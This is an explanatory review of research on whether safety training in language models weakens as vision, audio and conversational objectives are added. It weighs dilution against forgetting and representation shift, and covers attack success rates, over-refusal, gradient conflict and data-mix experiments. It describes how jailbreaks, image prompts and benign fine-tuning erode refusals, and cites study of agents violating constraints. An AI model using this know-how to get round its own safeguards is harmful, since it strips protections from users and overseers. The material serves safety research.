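# Is safety training diluted when a language model gains vision, audio and conversational abilities?

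## What the dilution claim says and what it must be told apart from

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it on an enormous body of text, then post-train it to shape how it answers people. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon or running a fraud. Over the last few years, developers have extended these models to handle images and audio. Text, images and audio are modalities, or kinds of input or output, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. Developers have also worked on making models chat more naturally, sometimes aloud.

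Models extended with new abilities are sometimes less safe than the models they were built from. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) compared three vision-language models with their underlying language models, and in every pair the version with vision gave harmful answers more often. One possible explanation is dilution, in which safety training has less effect on the finished model because it is a smaller part of a longer list of training objectives. Dilution is hard to separate from other causes because several other changes that could make a model less safe tend to happen at the same time.

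### How a model learns to refuse

Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to reply with similar refusals. This can take surprisingly few examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared a model trained without safety examples against versions trained with 500 and 2,000 of them. The examples made answers safer without reducing general performance, although too many made the model overcautious.

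Training on preferences comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those verdicts, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model on the compared pairs without a reward model. With either method, answers are usually judged on helpfulness, accuracy and style as well as harmlessness, so this is one stage where safety training could be diluted.

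Models can learn something rather narrow from safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of each reply. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock phrase like this is easy to learn and easy to lose because it has so little to do with what the user asked.

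### Two ways to add a modality

Most open models gain vision when a developer adds two parts to a finished language model, called the backbone. An encoder turns an image into a list of numerical vectors, and a connector, a small network, converts those vectors into a form the backbone can process alongside words. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training in two phases. Developers first train the connector on image captions, then train the connector and the backbone together on questions and answers about images. Training a backbone on image-text data so that it can use images is called vision adaptation. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) recounts that developers of some early models kept the backbone's weights fixed throughout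 training, but those models handled images poorly, and later developers let the weights change.

The language model backbone has already had its safety training before image training begins. Wang and colleagues note that the image data contain hardly any safety examples, especially in models from academic groups.

The alternative is to train one network on all its modalities from the start and do the safety training afterwards. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's GPT-4o as an end-to-end model of this general kind. This design has no earlier safety training for images to disturb. It also leaves no matching text-only model, so outsiders can only study how vision or audio affected safety by comparing the model with its predecessor, which will differ in many other ways.

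To make a model more conversational, the developer adds post-training objectives such as warmth or natural phrasing. The kinds of input stay the same, so neither route is needed. Spoken conversation is a mixed case because it also adds audio.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of safety in this literature is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ying and colleagues use,

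$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} J(F(x_i))$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful requests, $F(x_i)$ is the model's answer to request $x_i$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise.

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge, $J$. Ying and colleagues scored the same answers with four judges: a search for stock refusal phrases, Meta's classifier Llama Guard, and two OpenAI models given written instructions. On one set of requests about bias, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 70.0%, 3.3%, 5.8% and 5.0% respectively. The phrase search gives a much higher rate because it counts any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as a successful attack, including replies that decline in other words.

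Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Model A refuses all 200, so its attack success rate is 0%, even though it refused every harmless request. Model B answers 10 of the harmful requests and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. Its attack success rate is 10%, so on this measure alone it is the worse model.

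The refusal rate on harmful requests leaves out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) accounts for both by subtracting the refusal rate on borderline but harmless prompts from the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round safety training). If the harmful requests above are jailbreaks, model A scores 100 − 100 = 0 and model B scores 90 − 5 = 85.

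Lee and colleagues produced something close to model A by training a model on images and then, separately, on safety examples. Its attack success rate fell to 0.7%, but it refused 73.2% of the harmless questions in the XSTest test set, such as how to kill a Python process. Its backbone had already refused 68.0% of them before it gained vision. If a model moved from A towards B, anyone who measured only the attack success rate would see a loss of safety, but most users would call the change an improvement.

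### Share dilution and thin coverage

"Dilution" can mean two things, and they predict different failures.

The safety share is the fraction of training examples, or of total reward weight, that goes to safety. Share dilution is the claim that when this share falls, the model will refuse less reliably, even if no safety examples are removed, because each one competes with more material about other things. Suppose a developer post-trains on 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 concern safety, so the safety share is 10%. If the developer then adds 300,000 examples about images, speech and friendly conversation, none of them about safety, the share drops to 2.5%, and each safety example competes with more than four times as much other material as before.

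Thin coverage means that a limited number of safety examples is spread over more kinds of input. Suppose a developer can produce 12,000 safety examples. In a text-only model, all of them teach the model to refuse harmful text. If the model also handles images and speech, an even split leaves 4,000 for each. Even that is optimistic, because text, images and speech can arrive in seven different combinations, counting each one alone. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and Friedrich built 400 test prompts whose unsafe meaning appears only when text and image are combined. Separate safety examples for text and for images could miss all of these. Röttger and colleagues also found that models were safer when tested with text alone. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, describe new modalities as a new attack surface that bypasses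 existing safety training.

Share dilution and thin coverage can each occur without the other. If a developer increases safety data in proportion to the rest of the training data, the safety share stays at 10%, but some combinations of input may still have almost no safety coverage. If a developer trains a text model to be more conversational, the safety share falls but no new kind of input is added, so only share dilution could explain a loss of safety. Share dilution should also weaken refusals of text-only requests, while thin coverage may leave them intact if the developer maintains the original safety effort on text.

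The word "dilution" fits the limiting case badly. If the developer uses all 12,000 examples for text and none for images, the model gets no safety training for images. Many open vision-language models are in this position.

### Rival causes

Several other things can make an extended model less safe, or make it look less safe:

- Overwriting: later training changes the weights that carried earlier safety training. Researchers also call this catastrophic forgetting.
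- Representation shift: a harmful request in the form of an image produces internal states unlike those on which the model learned to refuse, so the refusal never starts.
- A changed safety recipe: the developer used different safety data or a different training method for the new model, for reasons unconnected with the new modality.
- An inherited weak backbone: the language model was never very safe, and the extended model is no better.
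- A deliberate cut in refusals: the developer wanted less over-refusal and accepted some more harmful answers as the price.
- Greater capability: a better model understands and can carry out harmful requests that defeated a weaker one. Röttger and colleagues call some vision-language models "safe by accident", because they failed to understand even simple test prompts.
- A measurement artefact: the judge, the prompts or the definition of success produced the difference. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstated harmful success two- to threefold when each model faced the attacks developed against it.

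Overwriting is the one most easily confused with share dilution. When a developer adds vision to a backbone, the image data contain almost no refusals, so the safety share of that stage is close to zero, but the stage also changes the backbone's weights. Both accounts therefore predict a less safe model. Mixing safety examples into the image data would not show which account is right, because replaying old examples is also a standard remedy for forgetting, and one that Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest. The two differ more clearly in timing, since share dilution involves objectives that compete within one stage of training, while overwriting involves a later stage changing the results of an earlier one. Share dilution can therefore occur in a model trained on all its post-training data in one mixture, even though there is no separate stage of safety training to overwrite.

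Overwriting doesn't need a new modality. Zhang and colleagues taught a Mistral-7B model to refuse harmful requests, using varied replies that addressed each request instead of a stock phrase. The model then gave harmful answers to 10.5% of test requests, which rose to 70.1% after further training on harmless text (benign fine-tuning). Most of the benefit was lost, but the varied replies still held up better than the alternatives they tried, so the content of the safety examples matters as well as the number. The objective used in the later training also matters, which a count of safety examples wouldn't show. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six training objectives on benign data and found little difference in safety at small scale, but sharp differences once training reached 200,000 to 400,000 tokens.

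### Who has come near the claim

No paper seems to argue for dilution, in either sense, under that name. *MMAligner* (2026) uses the term "semantic dilution" to mean that a request's harmful intent becomes less explicit when the request moves from text alone to text with an image. In four open models, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 31.61% on average after this change. Two other models compared the versions and judged that at least 97% of the unsafe pairs shared the same intent, so *MMAligner* attributes the drop to the safety mechanism. This comparison rules out less explicit intent as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much safety training the models received.

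Some researchers have made passing remarks that come close to the dilution claim. Ying and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training objective of learning from broad data conflicts with the safety objective of avoiding harmful material, but a text-only model would have the same conflict. Mitra suggests that the new architecture of Gemma 3, the first of Google's Gemma models with vision, may have disrupted the text representations that safety training had shaped, which is closer to overwriting or representation shift than to dilution. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, speculate that hard optimisation for capability in a small model "may leave less headroom for safety training". They were discussing a Qwen model's conduct as an agent, with no new modality involved, and they call the idea an untested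 hypothesis. "Headroom" also suggests a limit on what a small network can hold rather than on safety's share of training.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues consider "competing objectives", meaning that a model has to be relevant to the user's prompt and stick to its safeguards at once, and guess that this affects models with and without vision equally. They find forgetting more plausible, and think it more likely when the model has to learn an extra modality during the same training. They did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

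Wang and colleagues come closest to stating share dilution explicitly. They blame "data distribution biases", meaning that almost every reply in image-text training data complies with the request, so the model learns to comply whenever there is an image. They argue against forgetting as the explanation because a modest amount of further training brought the refusals back, even though it contained no harmful requests. For that training, they took harmless questions about medical images and replaced the answers with refusals. The proportion of refusals in the mix mattered a good deal. But refusing a harmless question teaches a model nothing about which requests are dangerous, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the backbone's safety training was "not lost but rather obscured". Their hypothesis is about the share of refusals, so it is a claim of share dilution only if refusing a harmless question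 counts as safety training.

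## How extra objectives could weaken safety training, and how to tell

A developer who trains a model on several objectives at once usually adds them up. Each objective has a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on it, and training reduces the weighted sum

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i L_i(\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $L_i$ is the loss on objective $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that objective. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, call this linear scalarisation and describe it as the default way to train one model on many tasks.

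Developers don't have to choose the $\lambda$s deliberately. If training averages the loss over all examples, an objective with $n_i$ of the $N$ examples has $\lambda_i = n_i/N$, so the weight on safety is the safety share. Because the weights add up to 1, adding an objective reduces the total weight on the old ones. Share dilution is based on this arithmetic, but a smaller weight doesn't necessarily make the finished model less safe. That depends on how long training lasts and whether the objectives interfere with each other.

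Counting examples can also overstate how much safety training contributes to the loss. Suppose 10,000 of 200,000 examples are safety refusals averaging 30 tokens, and the other answers average 300. If the developer averages the loss over tokens, the refusals make up 5% of the examples but get only about 0.5% of the weight.

### A worked example

Of the same 200,000 post-training examples, 5% are about safety. If the developer adds 800,000 multimodal examples, none of them about safety, and weights every example equally, the safety share falls to 1%.

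Training updates the model's parameters once per batch of, say, 64 randomly chosen examples. The average batch used to contain 3.2 safety examples and now contains 0.64. The chance that a batch contains none has risen from $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, to $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%.

With the larger dataset, more than half of the updates contain no safety examples, but the model still sees all 10,000 of them in one full pass. That pass takes 15,625 batches instead of 3,125, so the safety examples are spread over five times as many updates. If safety suffers, it has to be because of what the other updates do in between.

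But if the developer has a fixed computing budget and stops after 3,125 batches in both cases, the model trains on about 2,000 safety examples instead of 10,000. That reduction alone could explain a less safe result, without any competition between objectives. An experiment on share dilution therefore has to report how many safety examples the model was trained on, as well as their share of the dataset.

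### When the share still matters after long training

A model can see every safety example and still end up less safe if capability and safety need incompatible parameter values. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Capability is best at $\theta=1$, safety is best at $\theta=0$, and the two losses are equally steep (they have equal curvature). With safety share $p$, the combined loss is

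$$L(\theta)=(1-p)(\theta-1)^2+p\,\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives $\theta^*=1-p$, so the safety loss at the end of training is $(1-p)^2$. That is 0.25 when half the weight is on safety ($p=0.5$) and 0.81 when a tenth is ($p=0.1$). Longer training doesn't reduce the safety loss, because $\theta^*$ already minimizes the combined loss.

In the model's worked example, the safety loss is 0.90 when safety data make up 5% of the mix and 0.98 when they make up 1%. The extra data make little difference, but only because the loss is already high at 5%. Actual safety training doesn't work much like this. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a few hundred examples made answers safer without reducing general performance, which couldn't happen if every gain in safety reduced capability.

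Equal curvature is a strong assumption too. If the safety loss has nine times the curvature of the capability loss, a 10% share puts the optimum at $\theta=0.5$, where a 50% share put it under equal curvature. A small share can be enough if mistakes on safety examples raise the loss sharply.

Now give the objectives separate parameters, with $u$ affecting only capability and $v$ affecting only safety:

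$$L(u,v)=(1-p)(u-1)^2+p\,v^2$$

The optimum is $u=1$, $v=0$ for any $p$ above zero, so both objectives are fully satisfied and the share affects only the speed of learning. Each training step multiplies $v$ by $1-2\eta p$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.1$, halving the distance to the safe value takes about 69 steps at a 5% share and about 346 at 1%, or five times as many. A full pass through the larger dataset also has five times as many steps, so one pass brings $v$ about as close to the safe value in both cases.

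Real networks have billions of parameters and lie somewhere between these cases. Hu and colleagues studied a linear network in which $k$ tasks share a hidden layer of width $q$. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its best possible loss at once, however the tasks are weighted, and they note that the same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for capacity and the weights matter. This defines more exactly the "headroom" that Li, Fung and colleagues wondered about in a small Qwen model. In the narrow network, no choice of weights reaches some of the balanced compromises, so a developer who tunes the safety share may never find them. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) similarly concludes that large networks can bring the training loss to zero on every task if each task has some parameters of its own.

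Researchers disagree about whether safety has its own parameters in a language model. *SafeTune* (2026) cites work that finds safety concentrated in a small set of directions in parameter space, which broad training on other tasks overwrites. It also cites a finding that safety updates and capability updates can't be cleanly separated. The answer may depend on the training method. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), a larger proportion of general-purpose data reduced the safety gains when training could change every parameter. Confining safety training to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, preserved general performance.

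Even zero training loss on every objective wouldn't show whether safety training had been diluted, because many different models can fit the same training data and they won't all refuse the same new requests. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether giving some training examples more weight changes which of these models training finds. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one animal as on the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' classifications early on, but for most weightings the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later offered a theoretical explanation. Roughly, once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the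 boundary it eventually learns between the classes depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

This result is weaker evidence against share dilution than it seems, because developers train for much less time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while the usual practice was three or four. Penalising large parameters, a common precaution against overfitting, also preserved some of the weights' effect. They also found that removing examples of one animal permanently changed the classifications, and putting extra weight on the remaining examples didn't undo the change. The number of distinct examples can therefore matter even when their total weight stays the same.

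There is similar evidence from language models, though not about safety. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of about 1,500 general conversation examples and increasing amounts of maths and code. The models' conversation scores hardly changed, even though conversation became a much smaller share of the data. The share did matter where two kinds of data resembled each other. Coding scores fluctuated as the amount of conversation data changed, which Dong and colleagues attributed to code in some of the conversations.

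Safety is probably one of the skills whose training examples overlap with those of other skills. A request to kill a Python process resembles a request to kill a person, but the model should help with the first and refuse the second. Ordinary helpfulness data teach the model to comply with requests that resemble the ones it should refuse, so the share of refusals in the training data may matter more than the share of maths problems does. Pictures of charts and street signs overlap less with harmful requests, so by this reasoning they should do less damage per example than friendly conversation.

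### Sums of reward signals

In reinforcement learning, the developer adds up rewards instead of losses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_i(x,y)$ is the score that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ gets on reward $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that reward. The KL term measures how far the answers of the model $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

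If the two rewards are $-(\theta-1)^2$ and $-\theta^2$, the one-parameter result carries over, except that the penalty also pulls the optimum towards the starting point. Suppose the reference model is fully safe and the penalty is roughly $\beta\theta^2$. The optimum becomes $(1-p)/(1+\beta)$, so with $\beta=1$ and a 10% share for safety, the safety loss is about 0.20 instead of 0.81. A strong penalty helps keep a safe starting model safe, but it also makes an unsafe one harder to improve.

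Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on helpfulness alone and on safety alone. Training on helpfulness, with zero weight on safety, reduced the share of harmless answers from 69.24% to 38.88%. Training on safety raised it to 99.48% but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.33 to −7.21. The conflict was only partial, since their own method, which rescales the gradient for each objective, improved both, reaching 83.82% harmless answers and a helpfulness score of 7.48.

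Adding rewards can shrink safety's contribution to training when the training method rescales the total reward, as many do. Without rescaling, adding a reward to the sum leaves the safety reward the same size. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm sums the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each answer. If $n$ rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of one reward. Safety then contributes $1/\sqrt{n}$ of what it would contribute alone, which is half with four rewards and a quarter with sixteen.

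As with losses, a smaller contribution may only slow learning if the other rewards are unrelated to safety, but it does more harm if they favour unsafe answers. Suppose the model writes two answers to a harmful request. A curt refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for warmth, and a friendly answer that complies scores 0 for safety and 1 for warmth. The totals are equal, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the developer adds a reward for user approval and the friendly answer earns it, the totals become 1 and 2 and the advantages −0.71 and 0.71. Training now encourages the harmful answer, although the safety reward hasn't changed. OpenAI gave a broadly similar account of how a new reward signal affected GPT-4o in April 2025.

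The nominal weights can also be misleading. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two rewards on different numerical scales and found that the difference in scale alone made one dominate the training signal by a factor of about ten. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address this kind of problem by normalising each reward separately before adding them. They also rescale the total to keep it from growing with the number of rewards, so the $1/\sqrt{n}$ calculation still applies.

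Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to obtain than another, a model may optimise for the easy one even if the developer gives the hard one more weight. They had more success when they gave the easy reward only to answers that reached a set score on the hard one. Their experiments covered tool use, maths and coding, but a developer could do the same with safety by counting warmth only in answers that pass a safety check. Extra rewards for warmth could then never make up for failing that check.

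### Gradient conflict and projection

The toy models describe where training ends, while gradients describe each step along the way. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_o$ the gradient of the loss for everything else. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos\phi$, is negative. A small training step on one objective alone then worsens the other.

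A training step of size $\eta$ follows both gradients in proportion to their shares, and for small steps the safety loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_s\approx-\eta\left[\,p\,\|g_s\|^2+(1-p)\,g_s\cdot g_o\right]$$

The safety loss therefore falls only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>-\cos\phi\;\frac{\|g_o\|}{\|g_s\|}$$

If the gradients are equally long and $\cos\phi=-0.03$, a very mild conflict, the safety share has to be above about 2.9% for each step to make the model safer on average. The 5% share in the worked example is enough, but at 1% each step makes the model less safe on average. If $\cos\phi$ is zero or positive, any share above zero is enough. Without conflict, then, a small safety share only slows safety learning, and stronger conflict raises the minimum share needed.

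The same formula covers overwriting. A later stage with no safety data has $p=0$, so any conflict makes the model less safe. If the earlier safety training has fully succeeded, though, $g_s$ is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. The damage then comes from curvature, because any movement away from the minimum of the safety loss raises that loss, even if the cosine showed no conflict at the start. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) builds on this point by limiting how far fine-tuning may move a model in directions that would change its answers on a chosen set of reference prompts. It also shows that selecting training data by its relevance to the new task doesn't always prevent such movement.

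Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", because their average is still the right direction for the combined loss. They expect problems when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply. This is reasonable if the developer's goal is to lower the combined loss, but it is less reassuring for safety, because the combined loss can fall while the safety loss rises.

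Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. When two gradients conflict, it replaces $g_o$ with

$$g_o'=g_o-\frac{g_o\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

and does the same to $g_s$ with the roles swapped. If $g_o=(2,-1)$ and $g_s=(0,1)$, for example, the corrected $g_o'$ is $(2,0)$. The new task keeps its progress in the first direction and loses the part that would undo safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, correct only the gradient of the new task and leave the safety gradient whole. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, pick one of the two at random, so that neither objective always gives way.

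With the one-sided version, small training steps can't raise the loss on the safety examples, whatever their share of the data. *SafeGrad* also draws a separate batch of safety examples at every step, so the weight on safety stays the same however large the other dataset grows. If share dilution happens because the other data conflict with safety, this kind of training should prevent it. However, measurements differ on how often harmless data conflict with safety, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that choosing the least conflicting examples reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but still left it large.

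Projection can't remove a true trade-off. In the one-parameter model, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1. The one-sided version therefore removes the entire capability gradient, and the safety gradient alone moves $\theta$ towards 0, which worsens capability. PCGrad projects both gradients, which reduces both to zero, so training stops wherever $\theta$ is. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for two convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), PCGrad reaches either the optimum of the combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the random noise of ordinary training to make the second outcome rare. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse beyond the simple case of two convex losses.

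Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt the conflict-averse method to language models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They argue that a weighted sum can miss a direction that would improve both objectives, so they correct each update to try to find one. They limit the correction so that it doesn't favour an objective the developer gave little weight. They prove that any point where training settles is a critical point of the original weighted loss, where that loss is flat. The correction can lead to a better compromise, but the weights still help determine which one training reaches.

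### Six tests

Experiments based on the formulas could distinguish share dilution from the other main possible causes. The table lists the results we would expect from each cause acting alone, assuming that vision or audio has already made a model less safe.

| Test | Share dilution | Thin coverage | Overwriting | Representation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the safety share and change nothing else | Safety recovers | Little change, since the same kinds of input remain uncovered | Some recovery, since old examples counter forgetting | Little change on new-modality prompts |
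| Freeze the backbone during the new training | Text refusals stay intact | New-modality prompts remain unsafe | Text refusals stay intact | New-modality prompts remain unsafe |
| Compare text prompts with new-modality prompts | Both less safe than before | Text as safe as before, new modality less safe | Both less safe than before | Text as safe as before, new modality less safe |
| Run an equally long text-only benign fine-tuning | Similar loss of safety | No loss | Similar loss of safety | No loss |
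| Correct internal states without training | Little recovery | Recovery only where the model already recognises the harm | Little recovery | Refusals return |
| Change the order of training | One mixture of all the data doesn't prevent the loss, but a final safety stage does | Little difference | One mixture prevents the loss, and so does a final safety stage | Little difference unless the safety data include the new modality |

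Share dilution and overwriting make the same predictions for much of the table, and the order of training is the best way to tell them apart. An experiment could post-train two copies of the same pretrained model, each on a single mixture containing the same 10,000 safety examples, for the same number of passes. One mixture would also contain 800,000 image examples. If that model's refusals of text requests were weaker, this would support share dilution, because there was no earlier safety stage to overwrite. A third copy, trained with 800,000 extra text examples instead of the images, would show whether any extra data has the same effect. Dong and colleagues found both problems with maths, code and conversation. The abilities conflicted when trained together, and training on them one after another caused forgetting.

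To restore the share of safety data from 1% to 5%, the developer can either show each safety example a little over five times or write about 42,000 new ones. New examples also make the safety data more varied, and improve its coverage if some contain images, so a recovery wouldn't show that the share was responsible. Repetition changes only the share, though Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that extra weight on old examples may be a poor substitute for new ones. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used a better design, which varied scarcity and imbalance independently by training models on a grid of six quantities of harmful prompts and four ratios of harmless to harmful prompts.

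A failure to recover is also hard to interpret. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to control robots and found that their general visual ability collapsed, with one score falling from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in general visual questions at a one-to-one ratio didn't prevent the damage. The test didn't involve safety, but it shows that even a 50% share of the old material may not protect an old skill.

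Freezing the backbone protects text refusals under any of the four causes, because nothing that handles text has changed, so the useful test is image prompts. If the model still responds to them unsafely, changes to the backbone can't be the whole explanation. *MAPS* (2025) describes freezing parts of a vision-language model as a simple and effective way to preserve what it has learned. But a model with a frozen backbone may look safe only because it can't read a harmful image. Restoring the original backbone after vision training has a similar drawback. When *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) did this with Llama 3 and Mistral, accuracy on visual tests dropped significantly. Any such comparison needs a check that the model still understands the images.

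The text-only control has to match the vision training closely in number of tokens, step size and training objective. *Objective Matters* found that objectives that looked equally safe at small scale differed in safety after more training. A short control run could therefore make vision look uniquely harmful when any long training would have done the same damage.

Correcting internal states means changing the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt, usually to make an image prompt resemble a text prompt with the same meaning. To find what needs correcting, researchers can measure where a prompt falls on a scale between typical harmless and typical harmful requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for requests to locate something in an image. In one model, harmful requests averaged 0.08 and harmless ones 0.04, so the two were barely separated.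 After safety training, the averages were 0.49 and 0.11. But training can cause such a shift by teaching the model something new. If correcting internal states without training restored refusals, the model must already have had the ability to refuse, which would be hard to explain by either dilution or overwriting.

Ruling out the remaining possible causes takes ordinary controls more than special tests. An experimenter who trains both models from the same backbone can easily rule out a changed safety recipe, a deliberate cut in refusals and an inherited weakness. An over-refusal test shows whether the model has become less cautious in general, and a test of ordinary ability shows whether it now succeeds at harmful tasks it used to fail.

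## Experiments that change the share of safety data

Share dilution can be tested without images or sound, because if unrelated training examples weaken safety training, extra text should weaken it too. University groups can afford to run these text experiments. But the share is a ratio, so changing it always changes something else. Adding general examples to a fixed set of safety examples lowers the safety share but also lengthens training. Keeping the total fixed and swapping safety examples for general ones lowers both the share and the number of safety examples. Adding safety examples to a fixed general set raises both. Adding general examples comes closest to testing the share alone, but the early experiments added safety examples instead.

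### Adding safety examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the 2023 study in which a few hundred safety examples made answers safer, mixed those examples into 20,000 general instructions. Safety examples made up about 2.4% of the data when there were 500 of them and about 9% when there were 2,000. Touvron and colleagues at Meta ran a larger experiment for their *Llama 2* paper the same year. They trained six models on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful answers, and varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000, or about 10% of the data. With more safety data, answers to risky prompts scored higher for safety, and the average helpfulness score didn't fall. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. However, the model also refused more harmless requests as the safety data increased.

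Adding still more safety data can reduce general ability. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added different amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples and trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B with DPO. With 20,000 safety examples, a share of about 7%, Llama's rate of safe answers to difficult requests from a search app rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, and its average score on general tests barely changed. Tripling the safety data to 60,000 examples, a share of about 19%, raised the rate of safe answers only to 77.6%, and the average general score fell from 67.3% to 59.8%. Qwen's results followed the same pattern.

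In all three experiments, the number of safety examples rose with their share. The results show that adding more safety examples helps less and less, and that using a lot of them has a drawback. They can't show whether 500 safety examples would work as well among 200,000 general instructions as they did among 20,000, which is the comparison needed to test whether a smaller share weakens safety training.

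### Adding general examples

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* comes closer to an answer. It reports fine-tuning open chat models on the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, plus 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 general examples, so the safety share fell from 50% to about 17%. As the general data increased, the safety gains shrank and the models kept more of their general ability.

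They also compared safety data alone with a mixture of 4,000 safety examples and 12,000 general ones (25% safety data). The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning, safety only | Fine-tuning, mixed | DPO, safety only | DPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 0.05% | 16.25% | 15.95% | 29.95% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.05% | 15.30% | 6.45% | 21.15% |
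| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 0.00% | 29.35% | 0.05% | 37.20% |

The mixture was always less effective than safety data alone. After DPO on the mixture, Llama did slightly worse on this test than before any extra training, although it improved on the study's other two jailbreak tests. The general data for DPO were pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness, so they may have rewarded compliance directly. In that case, the general data would have conflicted with the safety data, which is worse than only outnumbering it.

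However, safety data alone is a poor baseline, because models fine-tuned only on it often refused harmless requests. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.48% to 9.34% after fine-tuning on safety data alone, but was 63.41% after fine-tuning on a mix of safety and general data. Part of the apparent loss of safety from adding general data therefore comes from the model answering questions again. The models fine-tuned on the mix stayed fairly safe on the other two jailbreak tests, with attack success rates of about 5% or less.

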